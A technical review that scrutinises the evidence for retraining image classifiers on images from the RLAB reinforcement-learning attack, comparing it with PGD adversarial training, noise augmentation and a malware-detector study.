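For comparison, they retrained other copies of the classifier on images that SimBA and Square Attack made from the same original pictures. They don't report the learning rate, the number of distorted images, or whether the classifier saw clean images during the extra epochs. The last detail matters because a classifier that trains only on distorted pictures can get worse at recognizing clean ones.

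### RLAB against its own retrained models

The first test used CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects in 101 categories. On both, as one would expect, RLAB needed more steps to fool the retrained model than the original, and it ended at a larger L2 distance.

Sarkar and colleagues don't report how often RLAB fooled the retrained model. Because RLAB has no limit on distance, it may still have succeeded on every image, with somewhat more noise. They also don't say whether they trained a new agent against the retrained model. An agent trained against the original model would probably still do fairly well, since the program ranks the patches separately for each classifier and the agent only chooses how many to change.

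### SimBA and Square Attack against the retrained models

The second test is whether the protection extends to other attacks. The table gives the error rates of a ResNet-50 under attack, so lower is better for the classifier.

| Dataset and attack | Retrained on SimBA images | Retrained on Square Attack images | Retrained on RLAB images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimBA | not reported | 99.80% | 7.81% |
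| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 55.83% | not reported | 51.61% |
| CIFAR-10, RLAB | 88.60% | 97.80% | not reported |
| Caltech-101, SimBA | not reported | 2.15% | 1.37% |
| Caltech-101, Square Attack | 32.77% | not reported | 28.75% |
| Caltech-101, RLAB | 75.00% | 75.04% | not reported |

Sarkar and colleagues compare the RLAB-retrained model's 7.81% error under SimBA with the SimBA-retrained model's 88.60% error under RLAB. The two results differ in the attack as well as the training. With no limit on distance, RLAB would probably produce high error rates however the model was trained.

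It is fairer to compare models within each row, where the attack stays the same. Only four rows include the RLAB-retrained model, and it has the lower error in all four. The margin is 92 percentage points for SimBA on CIFAR-10, about four points for Square Attack on each dataset, and less than one point for SimBA on Caltech-101.

The four-point margins are weak evidence. If each comes from 1,000 independent test images, it falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The margins are all in the same direction, so together they suggest a small real difference between these particular models. But Sarkar and colleagues report only one figure per cell, and retraining with a different random seed might change it by a few points.

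The table also omits the classifier before retraining. For CIFAR-10, the same paper lists a 100% success rate for SimBA against an ordinary ResNet-50. If that figure applies here, retraining on RLAB's images cut SimBA's success rate from 100% to about 8%, while retraining on Square Attack's images did not reduce it. The paper gives no such figure for Caltech-101, where SimBA had almost the same tiny success rate after two quite different kinds of retraining. It may therefore have failed just as often against the original model.

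Figures are also missing for each model against the attack whose images it was retrained on. If RLAB still fooled the classifier on nearly every image after retraining on RLAB's images, the low SimBA figure would be much weaker evidence of general robustness.

### What the 7.81% could mean

Sarkar and colleagues do not make clear whether they ran new attacks on the retrained models or tested them on stored images from attacks on the original model. They define the error as the failure rate on adversarial examples that the model receives, and mention "the same 1000 samples", which suggests stored images, but elsewhere they write about attacking the retrained model.

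If the test reused stored images, a low error would be weak evidence of robustness. SimBA stops as soon as the label flips, so its images lie just across the decision boundary. A slight shift of the boundary would correct most of them, and a fresh attack could find new ones. But the 99.80% in the same row makes stored images a less likely explanation, because images so close to the boundary would probably not all still be misclassified after retraining on Square Attack's images.

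The sample size is uncertain as well. An error of 7.81% would be 78.1 images out of 1,000, which is not a whole number. All four SimBA figures correspond to whole numbers out of 512, which is four batches at the group's batch size of 128. The SimBA tests therefore probably covered 512 images or a multiple of that. If they covered 512, the two models differ by four images on Caltech-101.

If the attacks were generated anew against the retrained classifier, training on noise could have made it less sensitive to SimBA's small steps, so that the attack ran out of queries before reaching the decision boundary. Retraining could also have made the classifier so confident that the probability of the correct class barely moved, which would stall SimBA. Running SimBA on log probabilities would test the second explanation.

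*Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) suggests a more skeptical reading of such results. After a classifier was retrained on images from an attack called GAP, the attack rarely fooled it. The paper concludes that GAP's images "are not very strong", since a small number of them was enough to defend against the attack.

Square Attack gives a better idea of how robust the RLAB-retrained model is. It still caused errors on 51.61% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 48.4% at the group's budget, which they don't state. They didn't run a white-box attack or AutoAttack. If the ratio of Square Attack's successes to AutoAttack's were the same here as for Croce and Hein's ten most robust classifiers, AutoAttack would break 65% to 78% of the images. The true figure could easily be higher, because this model was never trained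 against an attack that uses gradients.

### Errors on CIFAR-10-C

The CIFAR-10-C results concern accidental distortion. Sarkar and colleagues compare RLAB with three ways of altering training images that involve no attack. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and AugMix applies varied combinations of ordinary image edits. The score is the degradation error:

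degradation error = average error on corrupted images − error on clean images

| Training images | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | Inception v3 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAB | 6.0% | 11% | 9.5% | 8.83% |
| AugMix | 13% | 15% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| Mixup | 29.0% | 24.0% | 29% | 27.3% |
| CutMix | 31.5% | 33.5% | 23% | 29.3% |

RLAB has the lowest degradation on all three networks. It beats AugMix, the closest competitor, by seven points on ResNet-50, four on DenseNet and two on Inception v3. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2024) reports identical figures, so the two papers describe the same experiment, not a replication.

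The group also published a conference paper in 2023, *Reinforcement Learning Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack for Robustness Improvement* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues). In a 2024 demonstration paper, Sarkar and colleagues cite it for the claim that retraining "significantly improved robustness", but give no figures.

Degradation is hard to interpret without the clean error, which neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper gives for these models. A classifier with 5% errors on clean images and 11% on corrupted ones has a degradation of six points, the same as one with 20% and 26%. A classifier that guessed at random among the ten classes would have a degradation of zero. Retraining could therefore reduce degradation by raising the clean error, without making the classifier any better on corrupted images.

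The original classifiers are missing from this table too, so it doesn't show how much the five extra epochs changed.

The paper also doesn't report the error for each corruption separately. Three of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are kinds of noise, and RLAB's retraining images probably contained Gaussian noise, the filter used in its main experiments. If retraining cut the error on those three by 35 points each and did nothing for the other twelve, the average would fall by seven points, which is as large as RLAB's lead over AugMix on ResNet-50.

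If the 6.0% is an average over all 15 corruptions, good results on noise alone can't explain it. Even if noise added no errors, the other twelve would add at most 7.5 points on average, which would still be a good result. The 2025 paper describes an average over all 15, but the 2024 paper defines its average as covering the corruption techniques "used in this work", and its other experiments used only Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur. If the table covers only those two, it mostly tests the classifier on the kind of distortion it trained on.

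### The same noise in random places

None of these comparisons separates the agent's contribution from the effect of adding noise. RLAB's images contain noise in places the classifier is sensitive to. Images with the same amount of noise in random places might train the classifier just as well, and making them requires no agent, victim model or queries.

This is a serious possibility because plain noise works surprisingly well. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it further with Gaussian noise on half the images in each batch. The strength of the noise was crucial. At the best strength they tried, the network beat almost all earlier defenses on ImageNet-C, and the benefit extended to corruptions it had not trained on. This is close to RLAB's procedure without the attack,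 so a good score on blur or fog wouldn't prove that the agent's choice of patches mattered.

An earlier method was even closer to the missing control. According to Rusak and colleagues, Lopes and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to small patches of the training images. This also improved accuracy, but it didn't match the best results on ResNet-50.

Rusak and colleagues also found that learned noise can be better training material than ordinary noise. They trained a small neural network, the generator, to produce the noise that confused the classifier most at a fixed L2 norm, and trained the classifier against it at the same time. This improved robustness more than training on ordinary noise had, including on corruptions other than noise.

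Rusak and colleagues' method differs from RLAB's in two ways, however. Their generator treats every pixel alike, so it learns what kind of noise to add but not where to add it. They also regularly discarded the generator and trained a new one against the current classifier, a step they call crucial, and mixed in noise from earlier generators so that the classifier would stay robust to it. RLAB's retraining, as described, uses images made against the classifier as it was before the extra epochs.

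An easy control for RLAB would be to move the noisy patches in each retraining image to random positions, which keeps the L2 distance nearly the same. One copy of the classifier would train on these images, another on RLAB's images and a third on clean images, all for five epochs at the same learning rate. Testing all three and the original on CIFAR-10-C would show what the extra training, the noise and the agent each contribute. The four models should also be tested against SimBA and Square Attack, since Rusak and colleagues found that noise training slightly improved accuracy under adversarial attack as well.

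The agent's images would have to improve robustness enough to justify the computation needed to generate them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and RLAB averages 60 steps on each, so attacking the whole set would take about three million evaluations. Testing all 256 patches once per image would add 12.8 million. By comparison, the five epochs of retraining process only 250,000 images.

### Other studies

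No group outside Hewlett Packard Enterprise appears to have retrained an image classifier on the output of a black-box reinforcement learning attack. Domico and colleagues evaluate their agent only as an attack, as do Matthew Akers and Armon Barton. *ARLA* (IEEE Computer Society, 2025) reports that Akers and Barton's agent sharply lowered the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them defended. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) trains the classifier itself with reinforcement learning, an approach whose contribution to robust classification it describes as rarely explored.

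Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a defense that needs no retraining. Their agent changes up to 32 pixels in a traffic-sign image, and the classifier returns scrambled probabilities for every class except the one it predicts. The scrambling gave little protection. Against ResNet-18, the agent's success rate settled at about 74% whether it received true probabilities, scrambled ones or only the label. For some classes of sign, scrambling made the attack more successful.

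The method most similar to RLAB's retraining, *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), is white-box. It uses reinforcement learning to train a strategy network, which chooses PGD's perturbation budget (from 3/255 to 15/255), step size and number of steps for each image. PGD then uses the classifier's gradient to make an adversarial example, and the classifier trains on it.

The strategy network's reward has three parts. It grows when the image fools the classifier, when one training step on that image makes the classifier more resistant to a standard PGD attack, and when the same step improves the classifier's performance on clean images. RLAB's agent receives a reward only for fooling the classifier efficiently, and the image that does this best may not be the one that improves the classifier most in training.

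Jia and colleagues measured the effect of the extra rewards on a ResNet-18. With the first part alone, accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.06%, and with all three it was 49.89%. On a larger network, they added the learned strategy to three existing forms of adversarial training:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | With learned strategy | Clean accuracy | With learned strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
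| PGD training | 51.69% | 53.58% | 85.17% | 86.23% |
| TRADES | 53.40% | 54.15% | 85.72% | 85.24% |
| AWP | 53.90% | 55.52% | 85.57% | 87.74% |

The learned strategy raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and in two of the three cases it also raised clean accuracy. Training took about 40% longer on the ResNet-18. The gains are modest, but Jia and colleagues measured them against the same training without the learned strategy, and AutoAttack is a much stronger set of attacks than SimBA and Square Attack.

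## How the retraining compares with gradient-based adversarial training

LAS-AT makes new adversarial examples throughout training, as adversarial training normally does. Sarkar and colleagues instead attacked a trained classifier once and retrained it on the stored adversarial images.

### Why the examples must be remade

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Mądry and colleagues, treats attack and defense as two halves of one problem:

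minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, and the average runs over the training images. The inner part looks for the change to each image that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. PGD approximates the inner part. Under an L-infinity budget, it starts from a small random change and repeats

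δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and α is the step size. A common setting on CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. After the attack, the program updates the weights on the altered images, then attacks the next batch using the new weights.

The worst change to an image depends on the classifier's weights, so training can alter which change is worst. For example, a classifier might label a two-pixel image "cat" when its score, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, is above zero. If the weights are 2 and −1 and each pixel can change by at most 0.1, the worst change lowers the first pixel by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.3. If training then moves both weights to 1, this stored change has no effect because its two parts cancel, but lowering both pixels by 0.1 reduces the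 score by 0.2. If the clean image's score is now 0.15, the classifier labels the stored adversarial image correctly but misclassifies the image with both pixels lowered.

Retraining on stored RLAB images runs this risk, although five epochs at a reduced learning rate may not move the weights very far. RLAB also solves a different inner problem from PGD. It stops once the label flips, so its images may be only just misclassified, and it has no distance limit, so some may lie well outside any normal budget. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label flips but stays within the budget.

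### Training against an attack that stops working

Training with ten-step PGD takes a lot of compute, so many researchers have tried training on FGSM images, which need only one gradient step. The resulting models sometimes resist FGSM almost perfectly but have no resistance to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) observed catastrophic overfitting while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. In a single epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the classifier remained robust to FGSM. In another run, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11% and accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%.

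Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't correct it. The drift ends in gradient masking. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD changes fell from 0.82 before the collapse to 0.00 afterwards. FGSM no longer found harmful changes, so the classifier was in effect training on clean images, which explains why its clean accuracy rose. A three-step version of PGD was no better at detecting the problem, as measured accuracy under that attack rose to 86%.

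*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives results for a larger network at a budget of 12/255. FGSM training left it with 80.23% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Starting FGSM from a random point, an early remedy, also ended at 0.00% under AutoAttack, while two newer single-step methods reached 30.17% and 32.13%.

Pan's own remedy keeps a running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights do. After each epoch, the program runs ten-step PGD on held-out images and resets the weights to the average if accuracy has dropped sharply. The reset alone doesn't fix plain FGSM training, so Pan combined it with extra loss terms that keep the classifier's outputs on clean and altered images close together. On CIFAR-10, none of the four runs with the reset collapsed, compared with half of those without it, and accuracy with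 the reset averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack.

This remedy depends on an attack stronger than the one used in training, and Sarkar and colleagues ran no white-box attack on their retrained classifiers. Stored images are also easier to learn than FGSM's, because the classifier only has to learn the right labels for a fixed set, while FGSM makes a new change to every image in every epoch.

### What adversarial training achieves now

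The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with the figures for the first two classifiers taken from RobustBench.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% |

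Much of the improvement comes from training on more images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers add millions more from image generators. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network on up to 100 million such images and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are fitted constants, and A and E are unrelated to the accuracy figures above. According to the formula, N and D should increase at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. The formula also indicated that the previous record holder had too many weights for its training budget. A network less than a third of its size, WideResNet-82-8, did about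 one percentage point better with the same amount of computation. Krone and colleagues later attacked this smaller network with RIBA.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The test may account for part of this limit. AutoAttack fooled the WideResNet-94-16 on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the research team tried to label the altered pictures. If they had labeled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the altered pictures no longer clearly showed the labeled object. Leaving those out raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%. The study was small, and all three labelers came from the research team, but it suggests that an attack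 with a budget of 8/255 can change what some pictures show.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues used transformers instead of convolutional networks. They trained on a mix of real and synthetic images with ten-step attacks and TRADES, a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy. Their larger model reached 72.17% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the ordinary WideResNet in the table.

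Progress is slower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Wu and colleagues reached 82.45% accuracy on clean images and 44.07% under AutoAttack, while the best entry on RobustBench scores 75.22% and 42.67%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses an image generator's internal features as an extra training signal. This raised a smaller network's accuracy from 68.34% to 69.85% on clean images and from 35.72% to 36.27% under attack.

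Most adversarially trained models still lose some clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust models were 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average. The gap was 7.92 points for the 41 models matched with a classifier of exactly the same design. The corresponding gap for RLAB's retraining is unknown.

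### The cost for 50,000 images

A defender has the classifier's weights and can compute its gradient, so training against a black-box agent would need some other advantage, such as using less computation or producing better adversarial images.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so ten-step PGD takes 500,000 pairs of forward and backward passes per epoch. Each pair needs about as much computation as three evaluations of the classifier, so the total is equivalent to about 1.5 million evaluations. RLAB takes 60 steps per image, or 3 million evaluations if each step uses one. Testing all 256 patches at every step would add 768 million, though it is unclear how often the program runs these tests.

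| Attack | Evaluations for one set of images | Evaluations for a new set in each of five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.15 million | 0.75 million |
| Ten-step PGD | 1.5 million | 7.5 million |
| RLAB, one evaluation per step | 3 million | 15 million |
| RLAB, patches tested once per image | 15.8 million | 79 million |
| RLAB, patches tested at every step | 771 million | 3,855 million |

By the estimate most favorable to RLAB, generating one stored set of RLAB images takes less than half as much computation as generating PGD images for five epochs. This is because the RLAB images are reused. A defender could also reuse a stored set of PGD images, which by the same estimate would take half as much computation to generate as the RLAB set. If both attacks generate new images each epoch, RLAB takes between two and 514 times as much computation as PGD, not counting the agent's training.

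The gap would probably widen as the classifier became more robust. PGD takes ten steps however robust the classifier is, but an agent that runs until the label flips takes longer against a more robust one. RIBA, for example, needed about ten times as many queries against the WideResNet-82-8 as against an ordinary ResNet-18, even counting only successful attacks.

The agent's images could still be worth generating if they were better training data than PGD images, but no published experiment compares the two. Where gradients are available, reinforcement learning has worked better for choosing PGD's settings, as in LAS-AT, than for replacing PGD.

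### Where gradients don't help

Using an agent is easier to justify when the gradient is missing or misleading. For example, a camera system might round or compress each picture before classifying it. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't optimize through it directly. Defenders can often substitute a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient, as testers did to defeat MeanSparse, but some processing steps may have no good approximation.

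The distortion can also be binary. A pixel is either dead or working, and a gradient step can't switch it between the two. The gradient still gives a rough estimate of how much each pixel matters, so a defender could use it to choose which pixels to drop.

Needing only query access is a limited advantage for retraining, because someone who can only query a classifier can attack it but can't retrain it. The agent's images would be useful only if the classifier's owner accepted them as training data, or if the person making the queries was training a different classifier. In either case, random search methods such as Square Attack also work without gradients, so the agent would have to produce better training images than Square Attack with the same resources.

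### Hardening a malware detector

The best evidence for training against an agent comes from malware detection, where it is impossible to make many of the changes a gradient suggests. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) studies a detector in a commercial antivirus product. The detector reads a report of what a program did when it ran in a sealed test environment, including the files it wrote, the registry keys it read and the commands it executed.

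PGD can compute which change to the detector's internal numbers would make a malicious program look harmless, but usually no working program would produce those numbers. The agent instead chooses from edits that leave the program working. At each step it makes three choices:

- **What to do:** add an entry, replace one, or replace the entry that matters most to the detector, according to a separate explanation tool.
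- **Where to do it:** one of 13 categories in the report.
- **How to fill it in:** a random string, an English word, a word common in harmless programs, or a random mixture.

Some combinations aren't allowed. For instance, the agent can't delete anything, since that could require rewriting the program. If it renames a file, the software changes that name everywhere else in the report.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used 26,200 programs, about two-thirds of them malicious. They ran 15 rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, they trained new agents from scratch, added the altered reports to a growing pool, and trained the detector for one epoch on a mix of clean and altered reports. They needed new agents because the old ones often failed against the retrained detector, which still had weaknesses that a new agent could find. After the last round, they trained another new agent on reports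 that neither it nor the detector had seen.

The table shows how often that final agent succeeded. The agent could make up to 1,000 or 2,000 edits, and the average report has about 1,000 entries.

| Task | Training | Success, 1,000 edits | Success, 2,000 edits | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or harmless | ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| | gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
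| | against agents | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Which malware family | ordinary | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| | gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| | against agents | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

Training against agents stopped nearly every attack without reducing clean accuracy, while gradient-based training barely helped. This is a far clearer success than any retraining result for images.

The study is limited to one detector, and the final agent used the same kinds of edits as the agents in training. The agents also observed 32 numbers from inside the detector, so they were not strictly black-box attackers. The study has no control that retrains the detector on randomly chosen permitted edits. Some successful attacks on the original detector needed as few as ten edits, so retraining on random edits might have partly fixed its vulnerability.

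Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a detector withstands a share p of attacks exactly when the best possible agent succeeds on the remaining 1 − p. They call this a guarantee, but a trained agent may fall short of the best possible one. A success rate of 0% therefore doesn't prove that no successful edit exists, and neither does a failed attack on an image.

The malware study's retraining procedure would transfer to images more easily than its result. Sarkar and colleagues could train a new agent after each round of retraining, keep the images from all earlier rounds, and finish by testing against an agent that played no part in training. The poor performance of gradient-based training does not transfer, because any small pixel change that keeps values between 0 and 1 gives a valid image. Even for malware, running every altered program would have taken about seven years, so the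 malware team edited the reports directly, which took about 45 hours per training session.

### Small budgets and common corruptions

RLAB's best retraining results are on the accidental distortions in CIFAR-10-C, which adversarial training has had a poor reputation for handling. Rusak and colleagues found that ordinary L-infinity adversarial training could greatly reduce accuracy on common corruptions, especially fog and low contrast. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced much of the disagreement between earlier studies to the perturbation budget. Those studies used published models whose designers had chosen the budgets to resist attacks, and did not adjust the budgets for corruptions.

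Kireev and colleagues measured 73.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for a ResNet-18 adversarially trained at the usual 8/255, slightly below an ordinary model's accuracy, and 82.7% for one trained at 1/255. The next table shows their results with the best settings they found for each method. The drop is clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy, which Sarkar and colleagues report as degradation error.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | Drop | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
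|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 20.5 | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.6 | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.2 | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 12.0 | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 8.2 | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% | 8.4 | 52.3% |
| AugMix with a consistency term | 95.0% | 88.6% | 6.4 | 59.3% |

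Adversarial training with a small budget is a strong baseline on CIFAR-10-C, but it gained less than one point on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's classes. The negative findings of Rusak and colleagues on ImageNet-C therefore still have some support. Fog and contrast also remained a problem in the newer study, where every method tested reduced performance on them.

The difference between the two noise rows is relevant to RLAB because its main filter adds noise of one strength. Random noise of a fixed strength moves nearly every image the same distance, about 2.8 in L2 norm on CIFAR-10 for a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier trained only on such images can become tuned to that distance. Kireev and colleagues found that the loss of such a classifier was lowest near the training noise level and higher for weaker or stronger noise. Leaving half the images clean largely fixed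 this. RLAB's retraining could have the same weakness if it left out clean images.

RLAB's seven-point lead over AugMix could partly reflect a weak version of AugMix. Sarkar and colleagues report a degradation of 6.0 points for RLAB and 13 for AugMix on a ResNet-50. In the table, AugMix loses only 8.4 points, or 6.4 with its consistency term, which trains the classifier to give similar outputs for different edits of one image. However, the networks differ, and the sets of corruptions may differ too. Training with noise on half the images loses only 8.2 points and needs no attack, though noise is also among the test corruptions.

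Adversarial training can also improve accuracy when combined with AugMix. Kireev and colleagues added a variant of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal layers as well as the image to AugMix and its consistency term. Accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images.

The comparisons that Sarkar and colleagues published in 2024 and 2025 did not include an adversarially trained model as a baseline. Adding one would have taken little training time. Single-step attacks are sufficient for adversarial training at small perturbation budgets, and Kireev and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 this way in 1.3 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training.
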